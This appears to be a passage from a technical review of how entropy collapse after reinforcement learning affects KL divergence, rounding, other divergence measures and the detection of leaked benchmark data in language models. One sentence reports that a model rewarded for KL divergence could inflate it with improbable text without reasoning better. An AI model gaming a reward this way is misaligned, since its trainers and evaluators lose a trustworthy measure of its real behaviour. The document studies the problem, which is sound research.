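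The evidence of collapse is much stronger for RLVR. Collapse occurred in all 11 models that Cui and colleagues trained without countermeasures, and *STARE* still describes it as common with GRPO and its relatives in June 2026. It also occurs outside mathematics and programming, for example in the search agent in *What Broke & Why*. But many recent training recipes omit the KL penalty and include Clip-Higher or another countermeasure, and some models, such as ProRL and DAPO-32B, then finish with more token entropy than they started with. The controlled experiments also cover only open models with up to 32 billion parameters. An evaluator therefore can't infer that a model has collapsed just because it was trained with reinforcement learning, and has to measure its entropy on the prompts and at the positions that the evaluation uses.

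## Log-probabilities and KL divergence near zero entropy

Two outcomes are enough to show how log-probabilities and KL divergence behave when a model is almost certain. If options B, C and D of the running example are merged into one outcome, the base model's probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. For the trained model, the calculations below use 0.999 and 0.001, which are slightly more extreme than the earlier figures but easier to work with.

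### Small shifts that leave the answer unchanged

Let p be the probability of the top answer. Its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), equal the gap between the two logits, which is 0.85 at p = 0.7 and 6.91 at p = 0.999. Suppose some change to the prompt or the reasoning widens this gap by δ. The odds are then e^δ times as high, and the new probability is

q = p·e^δ / (1 − p + p·e^δ)

For small δ, the log-probability of the answer rises by about (1 − p)δ. With δ = 0.1, the rise is 0.03 at p = 0.7 but 0.0001 at p = 0.999. The same factor of 1 − p makes a few uncertain tokens dominate the log-probability of a whole text. If 190 tokens have a probability of 0.999 and ten have a probability of 0.5, the ten account for 97% of the total log-probability.

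KL divergence shrinks in a similar way. Putting q into the definition and simplifying gives an exact expression:

D(p ‖ q) = ln(1 − p + p·e^δ) − pδ

This is zero at δ = 0. Its first derivative with respect to δ is q − p, which is also zero there, and its second derivative is q(1 − q), which equals p(1 − p) there. For small δ, therefore,

D(p ‖ q) ≈ ½ p(1 − p) δ²

Shifting the logits by δ = 0.1 produces a KL divergence of 0.00105 nats at p = 0.7. In the trained model, where p = 0.999, the same shift produces 0.000005 nats, which is 210 times smaller.

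A value near zero correctly shows that the trained model's behaviour has hardly changed. But an evaluator who wants to know whether the model used a piece of information cannot rely on that value, because the information may have moved the logits as much as it would have in the base model.

### When the answer changes

If the two outcomes swap probabilities, the KL divergence is

D(p ‖ q) = (2p − 1) · ln(p / (1 − p))

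This gives 0.34 nats for 0.7 and 0.3, and 6.89 nats for 0.999 and 0.001. The trained model's value was much smaller than the other model's for a small shift, but it is 20 times larger for the swap. The swap also requires a much larger change in the trained model's logits, 13.8 compared with 1.7. The table shows the intermediate steps as the log-odds of the original answer fall.

| Fall in log-odds | KL, starting from 0.7 | KL, starting from 0.999 | New probability of the answer, starting from 0.999 |
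|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0011 | 0.000005 | 0.9989 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.0007 | 0.997 |
| 3 | 1.01 | 0.016 | 0.980 |
| 6.9 | 3.63 | 0.69 | 0.500 |
| 13.8 | 8.47 | 6.89 | 0.001 |

When p is close to 1 and the log-odds fall by d from a starting value of m, the KL divergence is roughly ln(1 + e^(d − m)). It stays near zero until d approaches m, then rises by almost one nat for each further unit of d. An average over many measurements can therefore depend on a single change of answer. If 99 measurements give 0.000005 and one gives 6.89, the average is 0.069, and nearly all of it comes from the one large value.

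Once the answer has changed, the KL divergence depends mainly on q(A), the probability that the new distribution gives to the original answer A. When p(A) is close to 1, D(p ‖ q) is approximately −ln q(A). The divergence is therefore about 6.9 nats if q(A) is 0.001, 9.2 nats if it is 0.0001, and 13.8 nats if it is 0.000001. In all three cases the model almost never gives A, and 100 samples would rarely reveal a difference between them.

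The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence matters most when only one of them is near-deterministic. Suppose probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001 change to an even split. The KL divergence is 0.69 nats with the original distribution first and 2.76 nats with the even split first. If the original probabilities had been 0.999999 and 0.000001, the first divergence would still be 0.69 nats, but the second would be 6.21.

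Lin, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *To Reason or to Fabricate*, show why this sensitivity to tiny probabilities is a problem when KL divergence is a training objective. They wanted a model to reason differently from a policy that had memorised the answers. A model rewarded for KL divergence could push it towards infinity by writing text that the memorising policy was very unlikely to produce, without reasoning any better. They replaced KL with a bounded measure.

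Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, score each token's importance using the KL divergence between answer distributions, then replace each score D with ln(1 + D). This reduces 6.89 to 2.07 but barely changes 0.000005. They then rescale the scores within each response to between 0 and 1, so if one token changes the answer, smaller effects elsewhere in that response are still close to zero.

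### Rounding in 16-bit arithmetic

Language models usually run in 16-bit arithmetic, which can represent only a limited set of numbers. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares the two common formats, BF16 and FP16. BF16 covers a much wider range of values, but FP16 is more precise because it uses 10 bits for the digits of each number instead of 7. The next number above 1 is about 1.0078 in BF16 and 1.00098 in FP16.

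BF16 numbers just below 1 are 1/256, or about 0.004, apart, so a probability of 0.999 rounds to exactly 1. If a program then calculates the probability of the other outcome as 1 − 1 = 0, a KL divergence with this distribution as its second argument is infinite, even though rounding changed the probability by only 0.001. FP16 would store 0.999 almost exactly.

Rounding the logits causes a different problem. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so a logit of 20 stored in this format cannot change by exactly 0.1. Computing the logits and log-probabilities in 32-bit arithmetic avoids both problems but doesn't undo rounding in earlier layers of the network.

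Such errors are hard to detect from accuracy. Qi, Liu and colleagues tested a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on the 2024 AIME with a limit of about 32,000 tokens. It scored 29.9% in BF16, 30.9% in FP16 and 28.4% in 32-bit arithmetic. But they also compared the log-probabilities that two programs computed for the same responses. The difference over whole responses was about 24 times smaller in FP16 than in BF16, where it grew with response length.

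### Different software, different probabilities

Reinforcement learning systems often use one program to write responses quickly and another to compute the training updates. Even with identical weights, the two give slightly different probabilities because they round at different points and add numbers in a different order. Ke, Cai and Wang (2026), in *Where Rounding Happens Matters*, found that the KL divergence between two widely used programs, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, averaged between 0.00038 and 0.00074 nats per token on three models. When they made Transformers round at the same points as vLLM in three parts of the network, the divergence fell by only 9% to 26%.

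These averages are of the same order as the 0.00105 nats from the small shift at p = 0.7, and 75 to 150 times the 0.000005 nats at p = 0.999. The second comparison exaggerates the problem for an individual near-certain token, where software differences also produce a smaller KL divergence. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show why. If ε is the difference between the log-odds that two programs give to a token, and k is the ratio of the two probabilities, then

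k − 1 = (1 − p)(e^ε − 1)

Here p is the probability from the training program. The factor 1 − p shrinks software differences near certainty, just as it shrinks real effects. Yu, Zhao and colleagues tested this on about 12 million tokens from a mixture-of-experts model, a network that sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. The typical size of ε varied by a factor of 1.8 between uncertain and near-certain tokens, while that of ln k varied by a factor of about 320,000.

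On a conventional model with 14 billion parameters, ε had a standard deviation of 0.0997, almost exactly the δ of 0.1 in the worked example. If the two distributions come from different programs, a shift of that size is indistinguishable from ordinary software noise, however confident the model is. For 3.7% of tokens, ε could not be calculated because at least one program's probability had rounded to exactly 1. The standard deviation was 0.29 in the mixture-of-experts model, where a tiny rounding error can send a token through different sub-networks, and 1% of tokens had differences of more than 1.05.

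Those figures describe chat models before the reinforcement learning in the experiments. Yu, Zhao and colleagues also examined the mixture-of-experts model after 86 training steps, using about 511,000 tokens from mathematics responses. If the programs agreed perfectly, e^ε would always be 1. Its average was 7.07 and the average of its square was 9.2 million, so the programs disagreed enormously on a small number of tokens. Qi, Liu and colleagues found an extreme form of this in training runs that were about to fail, where one program gave a token a probability near 1 and the other, with the same weights, gave it one near 0. A KL-based test that used probabilities from both programs could indicate a complete change of answer when the prompt hadn't changed.

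Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, found a larger discrepancy, this time between two copies of the weights. Training systems keep a precise 32-bit copy and round it to BF16 for the program that generates responses. Most single updates are too small to change the rounded values. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, fewer than 1 in 200 rounded weights changed at each step, and the rounded copy lagged 50 to 150 steps behind the precise one.

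Late in training, the log-probabilities from the 32-bit model and its rounded copy differed by an average of 0.10 to 0.16 per token on mathematics problems and about 0.45 on logic puzzles. The standard check showed a difference of only about 0.01 because it compares two programs that both use the rounded weights. The saved 32-bit model could score 12 to 50 percentage points lower than the rounded copy, so an evaluator who loads the saved model may be measuring a noticeably different model from the one that generated the responses.

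An evaluator who controls the whole set-up can avoid software noise. Ke and colleagues measured a KL divergence of exactly zero when they used the same implementation for both jobs and made its calculations independent of how many texts it processed at once. Evaluators can check any KL-based test by scoring the same unchanged text twice, under the conditions of the real comparison, and seeing how far the result is from zero.

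### Missing token probabilities

Some interfaces return log-probabilities for only the most likely tokens. This matters most when the model's answer changes, because the original answer may drop off the list. Suppose an interface returns five tokens and the fifth has a probability of 0.001. If the original answer is missing, its probability could be anywhere between zero and 0.001. The KL divergence is then at least 6.9 nats, with no upper limit. Substituting an arbitrary small number, such as 0.000001, for the missing probability makes the result depend on that choice.

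A common alternative is to merge all unlisted tokens into one category. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) keeps the 20 most likely tokens and the sampled token, and merges the rest. The resulting KL divergence cannot exceed the true one, because merging tokens removes any differences in how the two distributions divide probability among them. This method still needs the probabilities of the same listed tokens in both distributions, which an interface that returns a separate short list for each may not provide.

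The error can be quite small with access to the full model. *TROLL* (2025) calculates that keeping 256 tokens from a vocabulary of 151,936, while leaving out no more than 0.00001 of the probability, adds an error of at most about 0.00076 nats. That is negligible when limiting KL divergence to around 0.05 during training, as the paper does, but it is about 150 times the KL divergence for the small shift at p = 0.999.

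### Total variation and Jensen–Shannon divergence

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

It equals the largest possible change in the probability of any event, so it runs from 0 to 1. Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average, M:

JS(p, q) = ½ D(p ‖ M) + ½ D(q ‖ M)

M gives every outcome at least half the probability that either original distribution gives it, so this divergence cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.69 nats. Both measures are symmetric, so there is no direction to choose. The table shows both for the same examples, along with the change in logit difference (the gap between the logits of the two answers).

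| Measure | Shift of 0.1 at 0.7 | Shift of 0.1 at 0.999 | Swap of 0.7 and 0.3 | Swap of 0.999 and 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.0010 | 0.000005 | 0.34 | 6.89 |
| Total variation | 0.021 | 0.0001 | 0.40 | 0.998 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.00026 | 0.000001 | 0.08 | 0.685 |
| Change in logit difference | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 13.8 |

Pinsker's inequality connects total variation to KL divergence:

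TV(p, q) ≤ √(D(p ‖ q) / 2)

A KL divergence of 0.000005 therefore guarantees that no event's probability has changed by more than 0.0016. The true change in the example is only about 0.0001. For the swap of 0.7 and 0.3, the bound is 0.41 and the true value is 0.40. For the swap of 0.999 and 0.001, the bound is 1.86, which is useless because total variation cannot exceed 1. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the inequality is loose when the difference is concentrated on a few tokens, so it uses both measures.

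The inequality does not guarantee that KL divergence is small when total variation is small. If p assigns probabilities 0.999 and 0.001 to two tokens and q assigns 1 and 0, total variation is only 0.001 but D(p ‖ q) is infinite. This is the rounding error described earlier. Total variation is also less sensitive to missing tokens, because the uncertainty in it cannot exceed the combined probability missing from the two lists.

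Qi, Zhou and colleagues argue for limiting updates by total variation instead of the probability ratios that GRPO uses. When a token rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, its probability is 100 times as high, but only about 0.01 of the total probability has moved. A fall from 0.99 to 0.80 gives an unremarkable ratio of 0.81 but moves 0.19. When they compared two programs running the same mixture-of-experts model, the ratios fluctuated widely for unlikely tokens, while total variation was more stable.

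Bounding a measure doesn't make it more sensitive to small shifts. Total variation is about p(1 − p)|δ| and Jensen–Shannon divergence is about ⅛ p(1 − p)δ², so both contain the factor p(1 − p), which shrinks near certainty. In the table, total variation falls from 0.021 for the base model to 0.0001 for the trained one. *Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization for Efficient LLM Fine-tuning*, a 2026 paper on limiting training updates, approximates Jensen–Shannon divergence by the variance of the probability ratio and reports that these ratios cluster tightly around 1 for near-certain tokens. Bounded measures prevent a few extreme values from dominating an average, but they can't recover a small influence on an answer that stays the same.

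### Logit difference

Logit difference is the only measure in the table that gives the same result for the small shift at both levels of confidence. It equals the difference between the two log-probabilities, because the softmax subtracts the same constant from both logits. It became popular through activation patching, a technique for finding the parts of a network that produce a behaviour. Researchers run a model on two similar prompts, copy an internal value from one run into the other, and measure how the output changes.

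In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested how much the choice of measure affects the result. In one experiment, the small model GPT-2 completed sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Earlier research had identified two components that make the correct name, Mary, less likely. After Zhang and Nanda altered the prompt, the correct name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no component could lower it by more than 0.03. One of the two components lowered it by 0.022, too little to pass their detection threshold, but they detected that component using either logit difference or KL divergence. When a stronger alteration reduced the correct name's probability to 0.0005, they could detect both components using logit difference but neither using probability.

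The same compression occurs near a probability of 1. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 or by 40 percentage points, depending on the starting probability. In their example, where a larger version of GPT-2 names the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, the log-probability of the correct answer levels off after layer 17, although the model's confidence can still increase substantially. They prefer logit difference because the components of a network mostly add to the logits, so each component's contribution is roughly the same whatever the others have contributed.

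Researchers still use KL divergence for patching. Zhang and Nanda consider it reasonable when the whole output matters. In *Understanding Layer Patching in Model Size Interpolation* (2026), it worked better than cosine similarity for choosing which layers to exchange between a larger and a smaller model.

Logit difference can also give false positives, since it can rise either because the correct answer has become more likely or because the wrong one has become less likely. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that general damage to a model can look like a specific effect, because damage tends to flatten the distribution and so lowers whichever answer was more likely. They advise checking the two logits separately and computing several measures for each experiment.

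In a near-deterministic model, a large change in logit difference may also have little practical effect. If the log-odds of an answer fall by 3 from a starting probability of 0.999, the model still gives that answer 98% of the time, and the total variation distance is 0.019. Reporting this distance with the logit difference helps readers distinguish an effect on the logits from a change in behaviour.

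Logit difference also requires the evaluator to name a competing answer. This is easy for a multiple-choice question, but a free-form question may have thousands of possible wrong answers, and an interface that returns only the top tokens may omit the one the evaluator needs.

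## Detecting leaked test data from log-probabilities

A benchmark score should show how well a model answers questions that were not in its training data. But test questions sometimes get into that data, either by accident, when developers collect text from the web, or on purpose, to improve a model's ranking. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example responses. When the examples included solutions to half the questions from six mathematics and science benchmarks, the model averaged 47.2% on those benchmarks, compared with 38.4% when they did not.

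Developers often keep their training data private, so outsiders try to infer from a model's behaviour whether it trained on a particular text.

### Perplexity, Min-K% Prob and Min-K%++

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both directly raise the log-probability of the training text. The simplest test therefore checks whether a text's average log-probability is unusually high. Perplexity expresses the same quantity on another scale:

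PPL(x) = exp(−(1/n) Σₜ ln p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁))

Here n is the number of tokens. Low perplexity suggests that the model has seen the text, but most tokens in ordinary writing are easy to predict even if it hasn't. Min-K% Prob therefore averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely K% of tokens, usually 20%, because a text new to the model should contain a few tokens with low probability under the model.

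Suppose a text has ten tokens, and eight of them have a probability of 0.9 whether or not the model trained on the text. The other two, a name and a number, have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.05 if the text is new to the model, and 0.6 and 0.5 if it isn't. Perplexity is 1.72 if the text is new and 1.23 if it isn't. With K = 20, the Min-K% score uses only the name and the number, and is −2.30 if the text is new and −0.60 if it isn't. The average log-probability differs by 0.34 between the two cases, and the Min-K% score differs by 1.70.

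Min-K%++ also allows for positions that are hard to predict in any text. It first standardises each log-probability:

zₜ = (ln p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) − μₜ) / σₜ

Min-K%++ standardises each token's log-probability as z = (log p − μₜ)/σₜ, then averages the lowest K% of the z values. Here μₜ and σₜ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probabilities of all possible tokens at that position, weighted by the model's own probabilities, so μₜ is minus the token entropy. In the running example, option A's z falls from 0.63 in the base model to 0.05 in the trained model, while option D's falls from −2.4 to −18.2. Standardising therefore doesn't recover a useful signal from near-certain tokens, and a single unlikely token can dominate the score.

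In all three tests, text the model saw in training should score higher than unseen text, but only if the texts are comparable. A model may also give a text high probability because its style is familiar or its content is simple.

Researchers usually report a detector's AUROC, which here is the chance that a random seen item scores higher than a random unseen one. If entropy collapse moved every score closer to zero but kept the order, the AUROC would stay the same. It falls only when the gap between seen and unseen items shrinks relative to the variation within each group.

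### Detection scores before and after GRPO

Leaked test data is harder to detect in reasoning models, because an outsider has the test question but not the chain of thought that the model trained on. When Wang and colleagues scored the tokens of the questions, average log-probability had an AUROC of only 0.52. They then had the model write eight responses to each question and scored those instead, which raised the AUROC to 0.75.

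This changes what the test measures. The expected log-probability of a token drawn at temperature 1 equals the negative of the token entropy at that position. Wang and colleagues sampled at 0.6, which favours likely tokens, but their score still mainly reflects how certain the model is while it writes. The test now relies on the model being more certain when it answers questions it trained on.

After the fine-tuning, they trained the model with GRPO on problems from outside the benchmarks. The table shows the average AUROC over the six benchmarks. LiRA divides a response's average log-probability by its average log-probability under a reference model. RAFT is a different training method, included for comparison.

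| Detector | Before reinforcement learning | After 64 steps of GRPO | After 156 steps of GRPO | After 156 steps of RAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| Min-K% | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| LiRA | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.82 |

Average log-probability and Min-K% dropped to chance-level detection. LiRA was more robust, but it requires a reference model trained on similar data. Min-K%++ never worked in this setting.

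Each AIME has only 30 questions, 15 seen and 15 unseen, so an AUROC near chance has a standard error of about 0.11. OlympiadBench has 674 questions, which lowers the standard error to about 0.02. The AUROC of Min-K% on OlympiadBench fell from 0.69 to 0.49, far more than sampling error could explain.

The decline also occurred in other models, though not always to chance. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the AUROC of average log-probability fell from 0.85 to 0.59 after 156 steps. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it fell from 0.80 to 0.70 after 64 steps. The AUROC fell least on questions about subjects such as law, history and psychology, from 0.94 to 0.89.

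Wang and colleagues also plotted the log-probabilities of responses to seen and unseen questions. Before GRPO, the two distributions were clearly different. Afterwards, entropy was lower and the distributions were much more similar. The model still benefited from the leaked solutions, averaging 45.6% on the benchmarks, five percentage points more than a model that had the same GRPO training but had never seen the questions.

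Likelihood tests can also fail without any reinforcement learning after the leak. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned four models, which had already learned to reason by imitating stronger ones, on leaked questions with full chains of thought. Average log-probability then distinguished leaked from unseen questions with an AUROC between 0.55 and 0.63. Log-probabilities had risen by similar amounts for both sets, apparently because the models had learned something that applied to both. A result near chance is therefore not evidence of entropy collapse.

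### Entropy or the training objective?

Comparisons with other training methods suggest that additional training alone doesn't explain why detection fails after GRPO. The leak was still detectable after four more rounds of supervised fine-tuning on other data.

Like GRPO, RAFT samples responses and checks the answers, but it then uses only the correct responses for ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Detection remained largely intact in the Qwen model after 156 steps, although the AUROC of average log-probability on one benchmark, Minerva Math, dropped from 0.70 to 0.56 between steps 110 and 156. In the Llama model, the AUROC was slightly higher after RAFT than before. Training on a model's own correct responses is therefore not enough to make detection fail.

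A variant called RAFT++ adds the probability ratio and the clipping from GRPO. Average log-probability detected leaked test data with an AUROC of 0.58 after RAFT++ training and 0.74 after the same training without clipping. For GRPO, the AUROC was 0.61 with clipping and 0.73 without. Wang and colleagues conclude that clipping is the root cause of the weaker detection.

They support this with a derivation. Let ℓ be the average negative log-probability per token of a response. For a small training step of size η, the average ℓ of correct responses to a question changes by

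Δ ≈ −η · E[(1/n) Σₜ Ãₜ] + η · Cov(ℓ, Σₜ Ãₜ)

Ãₜ is the token's advantage, after weighting by the probability ratio and clipping, minus the average at that position. The first term describes how strongly training raises the probability of correct responses in general. The covariance is negative if training favours responses that were already likely. Clipping mostly removes updates from unusual correct responses, which makes the covariance more negative. Wang and colleagues argue that unusual correct responses are more common for unseen questions, so the model's certainty on those questions grows faster and catches up with its certainty on seen ones.

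The derivation assumes that reinforcement learning uses both the seen and the unseen benchmark questions, but the GRPO runs in the table used neither. It also treats each position separately, and its argument about the relative sizes of the terms is only informal.

Wang and colleagues also suggest that entropy drives the effect, because response length changed little and was similar after GRPO and RAFT. This is compatible with the clipping explanation, since clipping also lowered entropy in Jin and colleagues' runs, and in the derivation the model concentrates on its typical responses. The experiments changed both clipping and, probably, entropy, so they can't show which matters more. Some runs also stopped before step 64 because the model broke down, which may make the runs less comparable. A GRPO run with clipping and an entropy bonus would help separate the two causes.

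For leaks during supervised fine-tuning, the best-supported correction is to test a copy of the model saved before reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues ask developers to release such copies. Testing an earlier copy doesn't help detect questions that leak during reinforcement learning itself.

### Leaks during reinforcement learning

RLVR trains a model on its own responses, so no training step directly raises the log-probability of the question or of a reference solution. A leaked question might appear in training many times without its wording becoming more likely.

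Training on leaked test questions doesn't necessarily raise scores quickly. In the short GRPO runs by Wang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 39.7% when the training problems included half the benchmark questions and 40.5% when they didn't. Longer training could have a larger effect.

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models*, built a test bed called RL-MIA for these leaks. They added half the questions from the 2024 and 2025 AIME to a large set of mathematics problems and trained models on the combined set. They also used two kinds of logic puzzle: Knights and Knaves, where the solver works out who is lying, and SAT, where the solver looks for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. These puzzles were computer-generated, so they cannot have appeared in earlier training data. The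 detector has to identify the questions that the model saw during reinforcement learning.

Perplexity, Min-K% and Min-K%++ performed close to chance when applied to the models' own responses, with average AUROCs between 0.42 and 0.53. Low entropy alone was also an unreliable sign of leakage, because the models' entropy had become very low on unseen questions too.

The method that Tao and colleagues propose, Self-Critique, tests whether the model can leave its usual path. The model first writes its most likely response, and the program records the token entropy at every position, giving a sequence E₁. The model then sees this response and an instruction to solve the problem differently. Its second response gives a sequence E₂. The score is

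cos(E₁, E₂) · min(n₁, n₂) / max(n₁, n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the responses. The program adds zeros to the shorter sequence before it calculates the cosine. A high score means that the two responses have similar lengths and are uncertain at the same positions, which Tao and colleagues interpret as a sign that the model trained on the question.

The score can be fragile in a near-deterministic model, where only a few positions have noticeable entropy. If E₁ is (0, 0.9, 0, 0.1) and E₂ is (0, 0.8, 0, 0.2), the cosine is 0.99. If the second response instead repeats the first with one fully predictable word added at the start, E₂ is (0, 0, 0.9, 0, 0.1) and the score is zero.

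Self-Critique's AUROC averaged 0.70 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.64 on DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, compared with 0.59 and 0.54 for the best earlier method. Self-Critique needs token probabilities, but only a few at each position. On the 2025 AIME, its AUROC was 0.70 with the top three tokens and 0.72 with the top 50.

### Min-kNN Distance

In *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) compare whole responses instead. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and with DAPO, a related algorithm that uses Clip-Higher, and found that responses to the same question became more alike under both. The responses usually settled into two to four patterns of symbolic steps. They narrowed more for training questions, 45% of which had at most two patterns, compared with 22% of unseen questions.

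Min-kNN Distance turns this difference into a score. The evaluator samples 32 responses to a question and calculates the edit distance between every pair. The edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. For each response, the evaluator keeps the distance to its nearest neighbour. The score is the average of the ten smallest of these distances, and a low score suggests that the model trained on the question.

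Because the method uses nearest neighbours, it suits a model that alternates between a few fixed solutions. Suppose 16 responses follow one template and 16 another, with a distance of 0.1 within each group and 0.7 between groups. The average over all pairs is 0.41, which would suggest that the responses are fairly varied. But every response has a close copy, so the Min-kNN score is 0.1.

Min-kNN Distance had an average AUROC of 0.70 across eight models, compared with 0.60 for perplexity and 0.51 for Self-Critique. On the four models that Zhang and colleagues trained on the RL-MIA logic puzzles, it averaged 0.68 and perplexity averaged 0.53. The difference was smaller on the other four models, which were publicly released. On those, Min-kNN Distance averaged 0.72 and perplexity averaged 0.67.

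The results for the released models are also harder to interpret. The seen questions came from each model's training set, while the unseen ones came from other collections, including AIME and other difficult competition problems. Models may give longer and more varied responses to harder questions, whether or not they saw those questions in training. The puzzle experiments control for this better.

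Rewording the questions barely affected detection, with the AUROC falling from 0.72 to 0.71 on one model. This helps when a leaked question has been edited, but it also suggests the method might flag a new question that closely resembles a training question.

Self-Critique and Min-kNN Distance both detect training questions by measuring entropy collapse or the loss of variety that comes with it. They work only if the collapse is stronger on training questions than on others. Both would therefore be of little use on a model that gives near-identical responses each time it is asked the same question, whatever the question, or on one whose responses remain equally varied on all questions.

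However, Min-kNN Distance doesn't depend on low token entropy. It had an AUROC of 0.72 on DAPO-Qwen-32B and 0.80 on mathematics problems for the ProRL model, the two models in which Wu and colleagues saw token entropy rise while answer entropy fell. Because the method compares only finished texts, it is also unaffected by missing token probabilities and avoids most of the rounding problems described above. It requires 32 full responses per question, and detection was weaker for programming problems, with an AUROC of 0.69 for the ProRL model.

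### Internal representations

Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *LaRA*, avoid output probabilities altogether and look at hidden states, the lists of numbers that a network computes at each layer. Their method writes several questions similar to the one under suspicion and replaces an important piece of information in each with a blank. It then makes three measurements at every layer:

- how far the hidden state moves when the information disappears, compared with the movement for the similar questions;
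- how closely the direction of this movement matches their average direction;
- how much the hidden state varies between paraphrases of the blanked question, again compared with the similar questions.

LaRA's premise is that questions the model trained on produce larger movements, a closer match in direction and less variation. It standardises each measurement against questions known to be unseen, reverses the sign of the variation measurement, and averages everything over the layers. The user therefore needs access to the network's internal values and a set of questions known to be unseen.

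The table compares AUROCs from the three studies.

| Study and model | Perplexity | Min-K% | Min-K%++ | Self-Critique | Min-kNN Distance | LaRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.70 | – | – |
| Tao and colleagues, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.64 | – | – |
| Zhang and colleagues, average of eight models | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.70 | – |
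| Gwak and colleagues, Eurus-2-7B-PRIME | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.70 | – | 0.63 |
| Gwak and colleagues, LIMR | 0.73 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.44 | – | 0.80 |
| Gwak and colleagues, Olmo-3.1-7B-RL-Zero-Math | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.42 | – | 0.54 |

LaRA clearly worked on LIMR, but was close to chance on the Olmo model and did worse than perplexity on Eurus. Each test used only 30 seen and 30 unseen questions, which gives a standard error of about 0.08 near chance. All the unseen questions came from the 2026 AIME, so differences between the question sources may again have affected the results.

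Self-Critique has performed inconsistently across studies. On the two puzzle sets, Tao and colleagues reported AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.67 for their two models. Zhang and colleagues trained the same two models on the same kinds of puzzle and measured AUROCs of 0.43 to 0.54. Differences in the training runs or implementation could explain the discrepancy.

The low Min-K% values are also odd, because an AUROC of 0.26 is well below chance. Reversing the score would give 0.74, close to perplexity's 0.73 on the same model. The four released models in Zhang and colleagues' study show a similar reversal between the two scores. Both scores come from the log-probabilities of responses and should usually rank questions similarly, so one of them may have the wrong sign. The tables in these papers may therefore understate how well a likelihood test can separate the two groups, whatever the cause of the separation.

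### How small a leak an audit can detect

An AUROC describes single questions, but an evaluator usually wants to know whether a benchmark as a whole has leaked. Weak evidence from many questions can add up. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, calculate how much evidence an audit needs. If the model has seen a fraction α of the questions, the scores follow the mixture

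Q = (1 − α)P₀ + αP₁

where P₀ is the distribution of scores for unseen questions and P₁ the one for seen questions. Let e be the difference between their means divided by the standard deviation of P₀. Averaged over m questions, the score moves by α·e·√m standard errors. To detect the leak 80% of the time with a false-alarm rate of 5%, this has to be about 2.49, so the smallest detectable fraction is

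α_min ≈ 2.49 / (e√m)

The detection scores from Wang and colleagues show how reinforcement learning raises this limit. If scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, the AUROC of 0.75 for average log-probability before GRPO corresponds to an e of about 0.98. An audit could then detect a leak of about 10% on a benchmark with 674 questions, but with 30 questions, the leak would have to cover nearly half the benchmark. After 64 steps of GRPO, e falls to about 0.41 and the limit for 674 questions rises to 24%. After 156 steps, e is about 0.03, and an audit would need several thousand questions to detect a leak even if the whole benchmark had leaked.

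No detector can avoid this kind of limit. Shihab and colleagues prove that the performance of the best possible test depends on α·ρ·√m, where ρ measures how much the model's observable behaviour differs between seen and unseen questions. If there is no difference, ρ is zero and more questions don't help. Repeated responses to one question can make its score more precise, but they don't count as extra questions because the audit still has only one observation of whether that question leaked.

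A result of "no evidence of a leak" therefore means little unless the auditor also reports how large a leak the test could have found. The simple formula tends to overestimate power for small samples. Shihab and colleagues used it to choose sample sizes that should have given 80% power for nine combinations of model and text, but the actual power ranged from 1% to 74%. When they chose sample sizes by simulating the complete test on separate data, power was at least 78.5% in eight cases, and the method gave no recommendation in the ninth. These experiments used small models without reinforcement learning, so they show how to plan an audit but not how well one would work on a collapsed model.

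The choice of comparison texts matters as much as the number of questions. In six of their earlier tests, the seen and unseen texts came from different collections. A classifier given only the texts, without the language model, could tell them apart with an AUROC of 0.95. A leak detector could therefore do well on such data by recognising each text's source. The tests of Min-kNN Distance on released models and the tests of LaRA have the same weakness.

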